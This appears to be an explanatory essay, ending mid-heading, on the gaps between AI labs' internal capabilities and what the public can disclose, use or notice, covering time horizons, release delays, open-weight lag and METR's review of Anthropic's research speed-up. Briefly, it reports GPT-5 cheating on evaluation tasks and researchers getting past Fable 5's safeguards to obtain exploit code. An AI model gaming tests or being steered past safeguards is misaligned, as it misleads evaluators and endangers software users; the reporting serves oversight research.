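# How gradual capability gains in AI research become visible to the public

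## The stages between a research result and everyday use

Artificial intelligence (AI) models reach the public in stages. A company trains a model, its staff use and test it, and later customers can pay for it. A model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that programmers write. Its capability is what it can do when someone runs it with good tools and instructions, whether or not anyone outside the company has access. Frontier models are the most capable models that exist at a given time. The best-known companies that build them are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

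News coverage usually dates a capability from the day a company demonstrates it in a product. By then the capability has existed for a while, and different people could see it at each earlier stage.

### From research idea to revenue

A new capability often starts as a research idea, such as a different design for the model or a better way to choose its training data. Researchers try the idea on small models first, because large ones cost so much to train. Only the team and its colleagues can see the result, unless they publish a paper. Even then, readers learn that a method worked at small scale, which is some way short of knowing what a big model will do with it. (The company doesn't know that yet either.)

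A large model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model for particular kinds of work, for example by rewarding answers that pass a check. The second International AI Safety Report found that gains increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026*. This makes progress harder to follow from outside, because a company can keep improving a pretrained model without a huge new training run that outsiders could notice.

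Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, came out of this shift. Post-training teaches them to write out long working before they answer. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, warns that the category is a bit blurry, because around the same time developers also began to use more computing for each answer and to rely more on training by reward. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that using more computing for each answer can raise a model's effective capability well beyond what the amount of training would suggest. A developer willing to spend heavily on its own requests may therefore get more out of a model than its customers do.

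Developers usually deploy a model internally before releasing it to customers. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff or systems before, or instead of, public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) thought it likely that companies would use a growing number of their most advanced systems only in-house, possibly for those systems' entire working lives. Companies have said little about such use, but Charnock and colleagues collect some examples. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic said its staff used its Claude Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. Staff with access can see this use, but outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. A California law, SB 53, does however require developers to submit quarterly summaries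 of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

During testing, a few more people learn what a new model can do. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating on the tasks, and that OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results could be misleading. But outside testers can't always share what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

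Then the company announces the model, often with a long document of test results. At first, it may give access to nobody or only to a few chosen partners. Anthropic disclosed detailed scores for Mythos, including a large jump in cyber capabilities, before it released the model. At general release, any customer can use the model. Most frontier models stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and inspect its internals, and the developer can't recall those copies.

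A released model still needs a product around it: an interface, connections to files and other software, and a scaffold, which is the program that gives a model tools and lets it work step by step. This software can change what the model achieves, so improving it can bring out a capability at this stage without a new model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's estimated ability fell from 9.2-minute tasks to 6.0-minute tasks when METR ran the same set of tasks on a new testing system. The error ranges overlap a lot, but GPT-4o's scores were significantly higher under the older system in METR's statistical test.

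Some products become routine, meaning that people rely on them instead of just trying them out. An employer can see how its own staff use a product, and the developer can see total traffic. Everyone else has to go by surveys and what they happen to see at work. The last stage is revenue, which the company and its investors see as it comes in. Others wait for a financial filing, a press statement or a leak. The figure they get is often annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $1 billion of services last month has annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if it sold only $5 billion over the past twelve months.

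### Three meanings of "visible"

People who argue about whether AI progress is visible often mean different things by "visible". A capability is disclosed if somebody has told the public about it. It is usable if the public can try it. It is noticed if it has changed many people's view of what AI can do.

Suppose a company has a model that can read faded handwriting that trained archivists can't read. If the company publishes the test score in an appendix to a technical report but doesn't release the model, a few specialists will read about the capability. It has been disclosed, but nobody outside the company can use it and hardly anyone has noticed it. If the company instead releases the model without mentioning handwriting, perhaps because nobody there thought to test it, any customer could upload an old letter. If none does for months, the capability is usable during that time but neither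 disclosed nor noticed. In a third case, the company neither announces nor releases the model, but an anonymous account starts posting readings of famous illegible letters. Newspapers report this, and millions of people correctly guess that a machine produced the readings. They have noticed a capability that no one has disclosed and that they can't use.

Real cases are messier, but they have the same gaps between stages. The usual example is ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, which made the public notice something that programmers could already mostly use. Two people may both be right when one complains that a company hid a capability and the other replies that it was in the technical report all along.

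### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Companies mostly disclose capabilities as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Anyone can compare two models that took the same test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists some weaknesses of benchmarks. The tasks are often artificial. Benchmark makers often pick questions because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people. New models also soon get nearly everything right, and after that their scores barely differ. Models from 2019 would have scored zero on a test hard enough for this year's models, so no single benchmark covers the whole period of improvement.

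The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, statistically combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, but a 20-point difference doesn't correspond to anything outside the index.

METR's alternative measures capability in a unit that people already understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. At the short end, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's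 length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Each model tried each task about eight times.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to that decline:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and σ is a standard S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each model, the fitting procedure finds β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ of zero is one half, so h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

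Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Predicted success thus rises from 50% to 80% when a task is a quarter as long. Because the curve is symmetrical in the logarithm of task length, predicted success falls to roughly 20% when the task is four times as long (about four hours). The model therefore sometimes completes tasks well beyond its 59-minute horizon and regularly fails tasks well within it.

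A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours. It is most often misread as meaning that the AI can work alone for two hours, but AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The model also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

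The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A larger set of 228 tasks narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's human times also leave out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for those failures and got horizons 28–47% longer. The type of task makes a much bigger difference than any of these problems, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

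It makes sense, then, to treat a time horizon as a rough guide to the size of self-contained software tasks a model can handle, and to ignore small differences between rival models. Differences across years are meaningful because they are far larger than the errors. On the larger set of tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

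### One series on two scales

Time horizons range from minutes to many hours, so an ordinary (linear) chart squashes the early models along the bottom. Researchers therefore usually draw time horizons on a logarithmic, or log, scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Going from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as going from 16 to 32.

Suppose a company releases a model every six months and the horizon doubles each time. The table gives each point's height as a share of the full chart, with a linear axis from 0 to 32 hours and a log axis from 1 to 32 hours.

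| Model | Time horizon | Height on linear chart | Height on log chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 3% | 0% |
| Second | 2 hours | 6% | 20% |
| Third | 4 hours | 13% | 40% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 25% | 60% |
| Fifth | 16 hours | 50% | 80% |
| Sixth | 32 hours | 100% | 100% |

On the linear chart, little seems to happen for a year, and then the line rises steeply, with the last step covering half the height. On the log chart, the same six numbers form a straight line, and a reader would conclude that nothing unusual happened. Both charts are accurate. The linear chart shows how much longer the tasks got, which is what matters to someone with a four-day job to hand over. The last doubling added 16 hours, more than all the earlier ones combined. The log chart shows the rate of growth, and a change in that rate would appear as a bend.

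The bend in the linear chart is less informative than it looks. If you delete the sixth model and rescale the chart, the line seems to shoot up at the fifth instead.

Doublings that look equal on a log chart can differ in how hard they were to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in how difficult they are for AI. An increase in a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on the chart.

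METR's chart places each model at the date its developer first announced it, so it records disclosed capability. It does not show how long the developer had the capability before then, or whether progress between the points was smooth or came in jumps that the choice of scale can hide. It also does not show how people's use of current models helps fund the next one.

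## How far ahead of the public the laboratories are

Developers usually have a model for weeks or months before they announce it. The release gap is the time between a developer having a capability and the public being able to use it. The release date is easy to find, but the start of the gap is much harder to date, because companies seldom publish it and people can reasonably disagree about which event counts: the end of pretraining, the first version that staff could use, or an early experiment that showed a method would work.

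### Dated cases

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In between, OpenAI evaluated the model, attacked it to find weaknesses and kept changing it, so the version customers got in March differed slightly from the August one. This release gap is among the most reliably dated because OpenAI itself gave the starting date.

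The gap for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is less clear. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, puts it at ten months in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He counts from November 2023, by which time a project called Q* existed inside OpenAI, to o1's release in September 2024. The starting date comes from his own footnote rather than an OpenAI document, and it marks a research project, not a finished model. OpenAI therefore knew about the idea at least ten months before the release, but it probably had a model as good as o1 for less time.

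OpenAI handled o3, the successor to o1, differently. According to Epoch AI's list of model dates, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so the public knew about the model for almost four months before being able to use it.

The public learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do before it could use a comparable model. By Shlegeris's account, Anthropic published test results about a month after it began using the model internally. The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic's most powerful model* reports that Anthropic held the model back in April 2026 under Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme with selected partners. When Shlegeris wrote, Anthropic had no plans to release it. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, which Quartz (2026) described as its first general release of a Mythos-class model. If internal use began around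 March, the public waited roughly three months for a comparable model.

Even then, customers didn't get everything. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, but Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, at first without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and that it later apologised and made the restriction visible. A single model can therefore have several release gaps. The gap for ordinary coding closed in June, while the gap for breaking into software stayed open for nearly everyone.

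These cases can't give a reliable average. There are only a few of them, and people remember GPT-4 and o1 partly because the waits were long, which pushes the apparent gap up. But nobody can measure a gap until it closes, so any model still inside a company is missing from the count, and that pushes the apparent gap down. (It's like estimating the length of hospital stays from discharged patients only.)

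### What people inside know

Shlegeris also estimated how much outsiders miss overall. He thinks someone trying to make AI go well would gain as much from joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and seeing what employees see as from learning now everything that person would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. He says this is similar to the median view among the company staff he has asked.

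He reached this conclusion by judgement rather than calculation. He thinks employees' biggest advantage is in safety work, where they know far more than the public about how companies train models to behave well and what tends to go wrong. They can also see how their colleagues react to bad news.

He gives less weight to early knowledge of capabilities, because companies now usually release a model soon after they finish training and testing it. Employees mostly know about their own company's models. ChatGPT's reception surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, was better than most staff at US companies seem to have expected.

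Technical secrets matter least in his estimate. Open-weight models aren't far behind, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data, which suggests that the leading companies don't have much secret know-how. One exception he lists is that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before Google's DeepMind published them.

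Shlegeris says he isn't very sure of this guess, and it's probably too low for most people. He hears industry rumours and talks to researchers at these companies all the time, so someone who follows AI through newspapers would learn much more from a job at OpenAI than he would. The figure also covers every kind of private information that bears on safety, so it can't be used to work out how old a typical model is on release day.

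Shlegeris expects the laboratories' lead over the public to shrink in the near term. OpenAI's lead over its competitors is much smaller than it was after ChatGPT, so it probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. But the trend could reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its AI is speeding up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release models, and could keep its best ones for research while selling weaker ones. Shlegeris worries that companies would then be most secretive when the information mattered most.

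By November 2026, some insiders were saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. Mills (2026) reported this in *AI employees sound alarm*, a story for the news site Axios that drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources also said that many employees no longer thought these models could be released safely. People inside and outside the companies were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. One idea was to keep the strongest models inside and sell outsiders products built on them.

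OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist.

Two dozen people is a lot for a story of this kind, and they were close to the events. But Mills doesn't name them, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also imprecise, and Mills doesn't say when the companies finished these models. Still, both companies have published results from unreleased models, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the basic claim doesn't depend on anonymous sources. I would trust the story's claim that the gap exists, but I would trust its description of the gap's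 size much less.

Shlegeris and Mills don't necessarily disagree. He wrote months earlier, before any Mythos-class model had reached the public. He also measured the lead in months of foresight, while her sources talked about power, which can increase a lot in a few months.

### How much a few months can hide

Take a company whose best internal model has a time horizon that doubles every four months. The company releases a model every six months, and each one is 2.5 months old on release day. (The 2.5 is borrowed from Shlegeris as a plausible age, even though he was measuring something broader.) If the public's best model is *a* months old and the horizon doubles every *d* months, then the internal model is ahead by a factor of

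2^(a / d)

On release day, the internal model is ahead of the public one by a factor of 2^(2.5/4), or about 1.5. The public model then stays the same for six months while work inside the laboratory continues. Just before the next release, the public model is 8.5 months old and the internal model is ahead by a factor of 2^(8.5/4), or about 4.4. Outsiders see none of the progress between releases, only a jump of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times, at each release.

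If the internal model can handle 16-hour tasks on release day, the model customers get can handle tasks of about 10 hours. Six months later, the internal model can handle 45-hour tasks, while customers still have the 10-hour model.

Now let the horizon double every two months and leave the company's schedule alone.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Step the public sees at each release | 2.8× | 8× |
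| Internal lead on release day | 1.5× | 2.4× |
| Internal lead just before the next release | 4.4× | 19× |

The same delays now hide far more progress, so if the company kept its old release habits, it would get further ahead of the public without deciding to or becoming more secretive. To keep its maximum lead at 4.4, it would have to release a model every three months and have each one out within about five weeks.

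The faster column is plausible. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

Competition reduces the public's lag even if no company releases models more often. If two equally good companies each release a model every six months, with their releases staggered by three months, the public's best model is never more than 5.5 months old. In the slower case, this cuts the maximum lead from 4.4 to about 2.6.

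Real progress is lumpier than this, companies also improve models after release, and they sometimes announce results early.

### What shortens and lengthens the gap

Competition and the need for revenue shorten the gap between laboratories and the public. A finished model earns nothing from customers until it is released, and its advantage over other companies' models may not last. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's profile of Amodei, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release in February 2025, and Anthropic was trying to keep up with competitors who were rushing out their own models. Senior members of its safety team then warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone make bioweapons.

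In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They were worried about AI development as a whole, not release dates, but a company that fears falling behind has the same reason to release its models early.

Model releases have become frequent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 about ten weeks apart between November 2025 and April 2026, according to Epoch AI's dates. This pace keeps the public's best model from getting much older after its release, but it doesn't show that each model was new on release day, since a laboratory could release models this often and still hold each one for many months first.

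Safety testing lengthens the gap, and took up at least part of GPT-4's seven months. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave, according to Quartz. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Testing takes longer for models with more dangerous abilities, so the release of the most capable models may be delayed the most.

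The cost of serving customers probably matters too, though the evidence is indirect. Every request uses computing power that the developer could use for research or for a cheaper model. Emberson and Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 in July, most subscription plans covered it only up to half of their weekly usage limit, and after a week customers had to pay for it with credits. These restrictions look like rationing, but they don't prove that a chip shortage has delayed any particular release.

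Companies also delay releases to protect secrets. A release shows rivals that something is possible, and they may work out how to do it. Shlegeris says OpenAI was at first quite secretive about the training method behind its reasoning models, although he has heard that it wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about it.

Governments can delay a model's release by asking for early access. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), an executive order in June 2026 told US agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. This could add up to a month to the laboratories' lead over the public, or almost nothing if officials test a model while the company is still doing its own checks.

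### Releases that stopped or went backwards

Ten days after that order, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models that people were already using. The company had released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls required the company to block foreign nationals, wherever they were. Because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, it cut off all users of both models. Its other models stayed available.

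Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its own tests, Anthropic found that many weaker models could do the same, and it argued that the technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, but others could check its comparison with weaker models.

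The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on 30 June, as Miller (2026) confirmed in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the government later restricted OpenAI's models too.

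Amodei argued in an essay published on 10 June that governments should have legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail independent safety tests. By November he wanted governments to be able to block internal training and use as well, under a process that would prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) explained why the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan (2026) notes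 in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

The measures affect the release gap in different ways, though news coverage tended to treat them as one pause. If a company stops general releases but keeps working, the gap grows by a day every day. Delaying a training run postpones the capability, so it holds back the company as well as the public. The 14-day wait restricts only the company's own research, so in principle customers could be using a new model before the company's researchers are allowed to build on it.

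None of these measures delays AI development for long, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, estimates from its model that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research continues, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. If a company kept up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to very large effects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The forecasters consider these estimates very uncertain, but if they're roughly right, a pause on releases could keep new models from the public for months while barely slowing the work inside the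 laboratories.

### The further delay to open-weight models

People who want an open-weight model wait longer still. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. To calculate the lag for each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted the time back to the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months.

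The difference in scores was about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The lag may have grown a little, but the one-month increase is smaller than the two months by which the estimate varies with the strictness of the comparison.

Other estimates mostly run longer:

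- yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.
- The UK AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

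Open-weight models may lag by as much as eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch thinks this is plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks. If so, the four-month figure understates the lag, and the longer figures better indicate how these models would do on unfamiliar work.

Unlike the release gap, this lag mostly reflects how fast others can catch up, and only partly anyone's decision to withhold a model. Anthropic could close its release gap on a given model by releasing it, but an open-weight developer, usually a different company with fewer chips, has to build a model that good. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall it and users can strip out its safeguards, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within hours.

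If closed models are 2.5 months old at release and open-weight models take another four months to match them, the best open-weight model is about six and a half months behind the closed companies' internal models. With a horizon that doubles every four months, the internal models' horizon is about three times as long.

Epoch can only measure the lag between closed and open-weight models using those with enough public test results, and it warns that leading companies don't always release their best models. If those companies stopped releasing models while open-weight developers kept releasing theirs, the measured lag would shrink towards zero, even as the companies' internal models pulled further ahead.

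## How outsiders learn about models that are not released

Outsiders cannot try a model that a company has not released, so they have to infer what it can do from other evidence. The company controls most of that evidence, since it writes the reports, chooses which results to publish and decides what visiting evaluators may disclose. It has less control over accidents and leaks, but those give incomplete information.

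### What companies write about their own models

System cards, the documents of test results that companies publish at launch, mostly cover models that customers are about to get. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which also cover models it doesn't intend to sell.

The public learned about one unreleased model, Model 2, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them.

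It's hard to tell from the report how much better Model 2 was. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out two scores that suggest gains of different sizes. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't focus on the general skills that the index measures. If so, the index understates how useful the model was to the company. Outsiders can't check this because the CoBench problems are private.

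The information was also a month old when it came out, since the report covered models only up to 15 July. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Companies also cut material from these documents. Anthropic said it cut some text from its *2025 pilot risk report* because it could help people misuse AI, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publishing.

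Some of the evidence that companies publish is weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was little help in judging the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should run such surveys instead.

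### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning, so whether the speed-up is above or below twofold matters more than the difference between, say, 1.6 and 1.7.

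In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

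The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.3, so readers couldn't have known how close the company was to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost three months after the public version.

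### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On the same day, METR published the results of a much larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked from records and interviews at Anthropic in the autumn, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It had been given broader access earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning.

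METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, about eleven weeks, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing, staffing and AI use, and Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

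Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table lists this estimate with the other figures, which don't all measure the same thing.

| Figure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× wouldn't have surprised it |
| Index scores, Anthropic's models only | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
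| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Index scores, all developers' models | 1.4× |
| Staff polls about their own work | About 12× |

This is the same index on which Model 2 gained only 1.5 points. A speed-up of 1.9 means that Anthropic's scores rose about as much in the past year as they would have in almost two years at the old rate. The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the test tasks, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

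METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely, and they helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in a recent system card, to 1.9.

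METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

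The staff polls are much weaker evidence. They were informal votes on Slack, the company's chat system, and the average answer was that the best internal model made people 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how that figure and a doubling of overall progress could both be right. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

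Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

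With the same computing power, improving methods *s* times as fast takes *s*² times as much labour, or four to nine times as much if *s* is between two and three. She raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour counted for only a third and compute for two thirds, the required increase would be *s*³, or 8 to 27 times, before any allowance for harder ideas.

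Readers can't check most of METR's case. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Cotra, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, among other things. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

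Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible, since a list of what sped Anthropic up would be useful to any competitor. But a company that simply wanted privacy would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell which motive applies without seeing the redacted text. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

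METR's conclusions deserve considerable trust, mainly because it published some that were awkward for Anthropic. But Anthropic had invited METR in and could refuse individual requests, so an evaluator in this position depends on the company's goodwill. Press coverage can also omit qualifications. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate was for well-specified tasks.

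### What the law makes companies disclose

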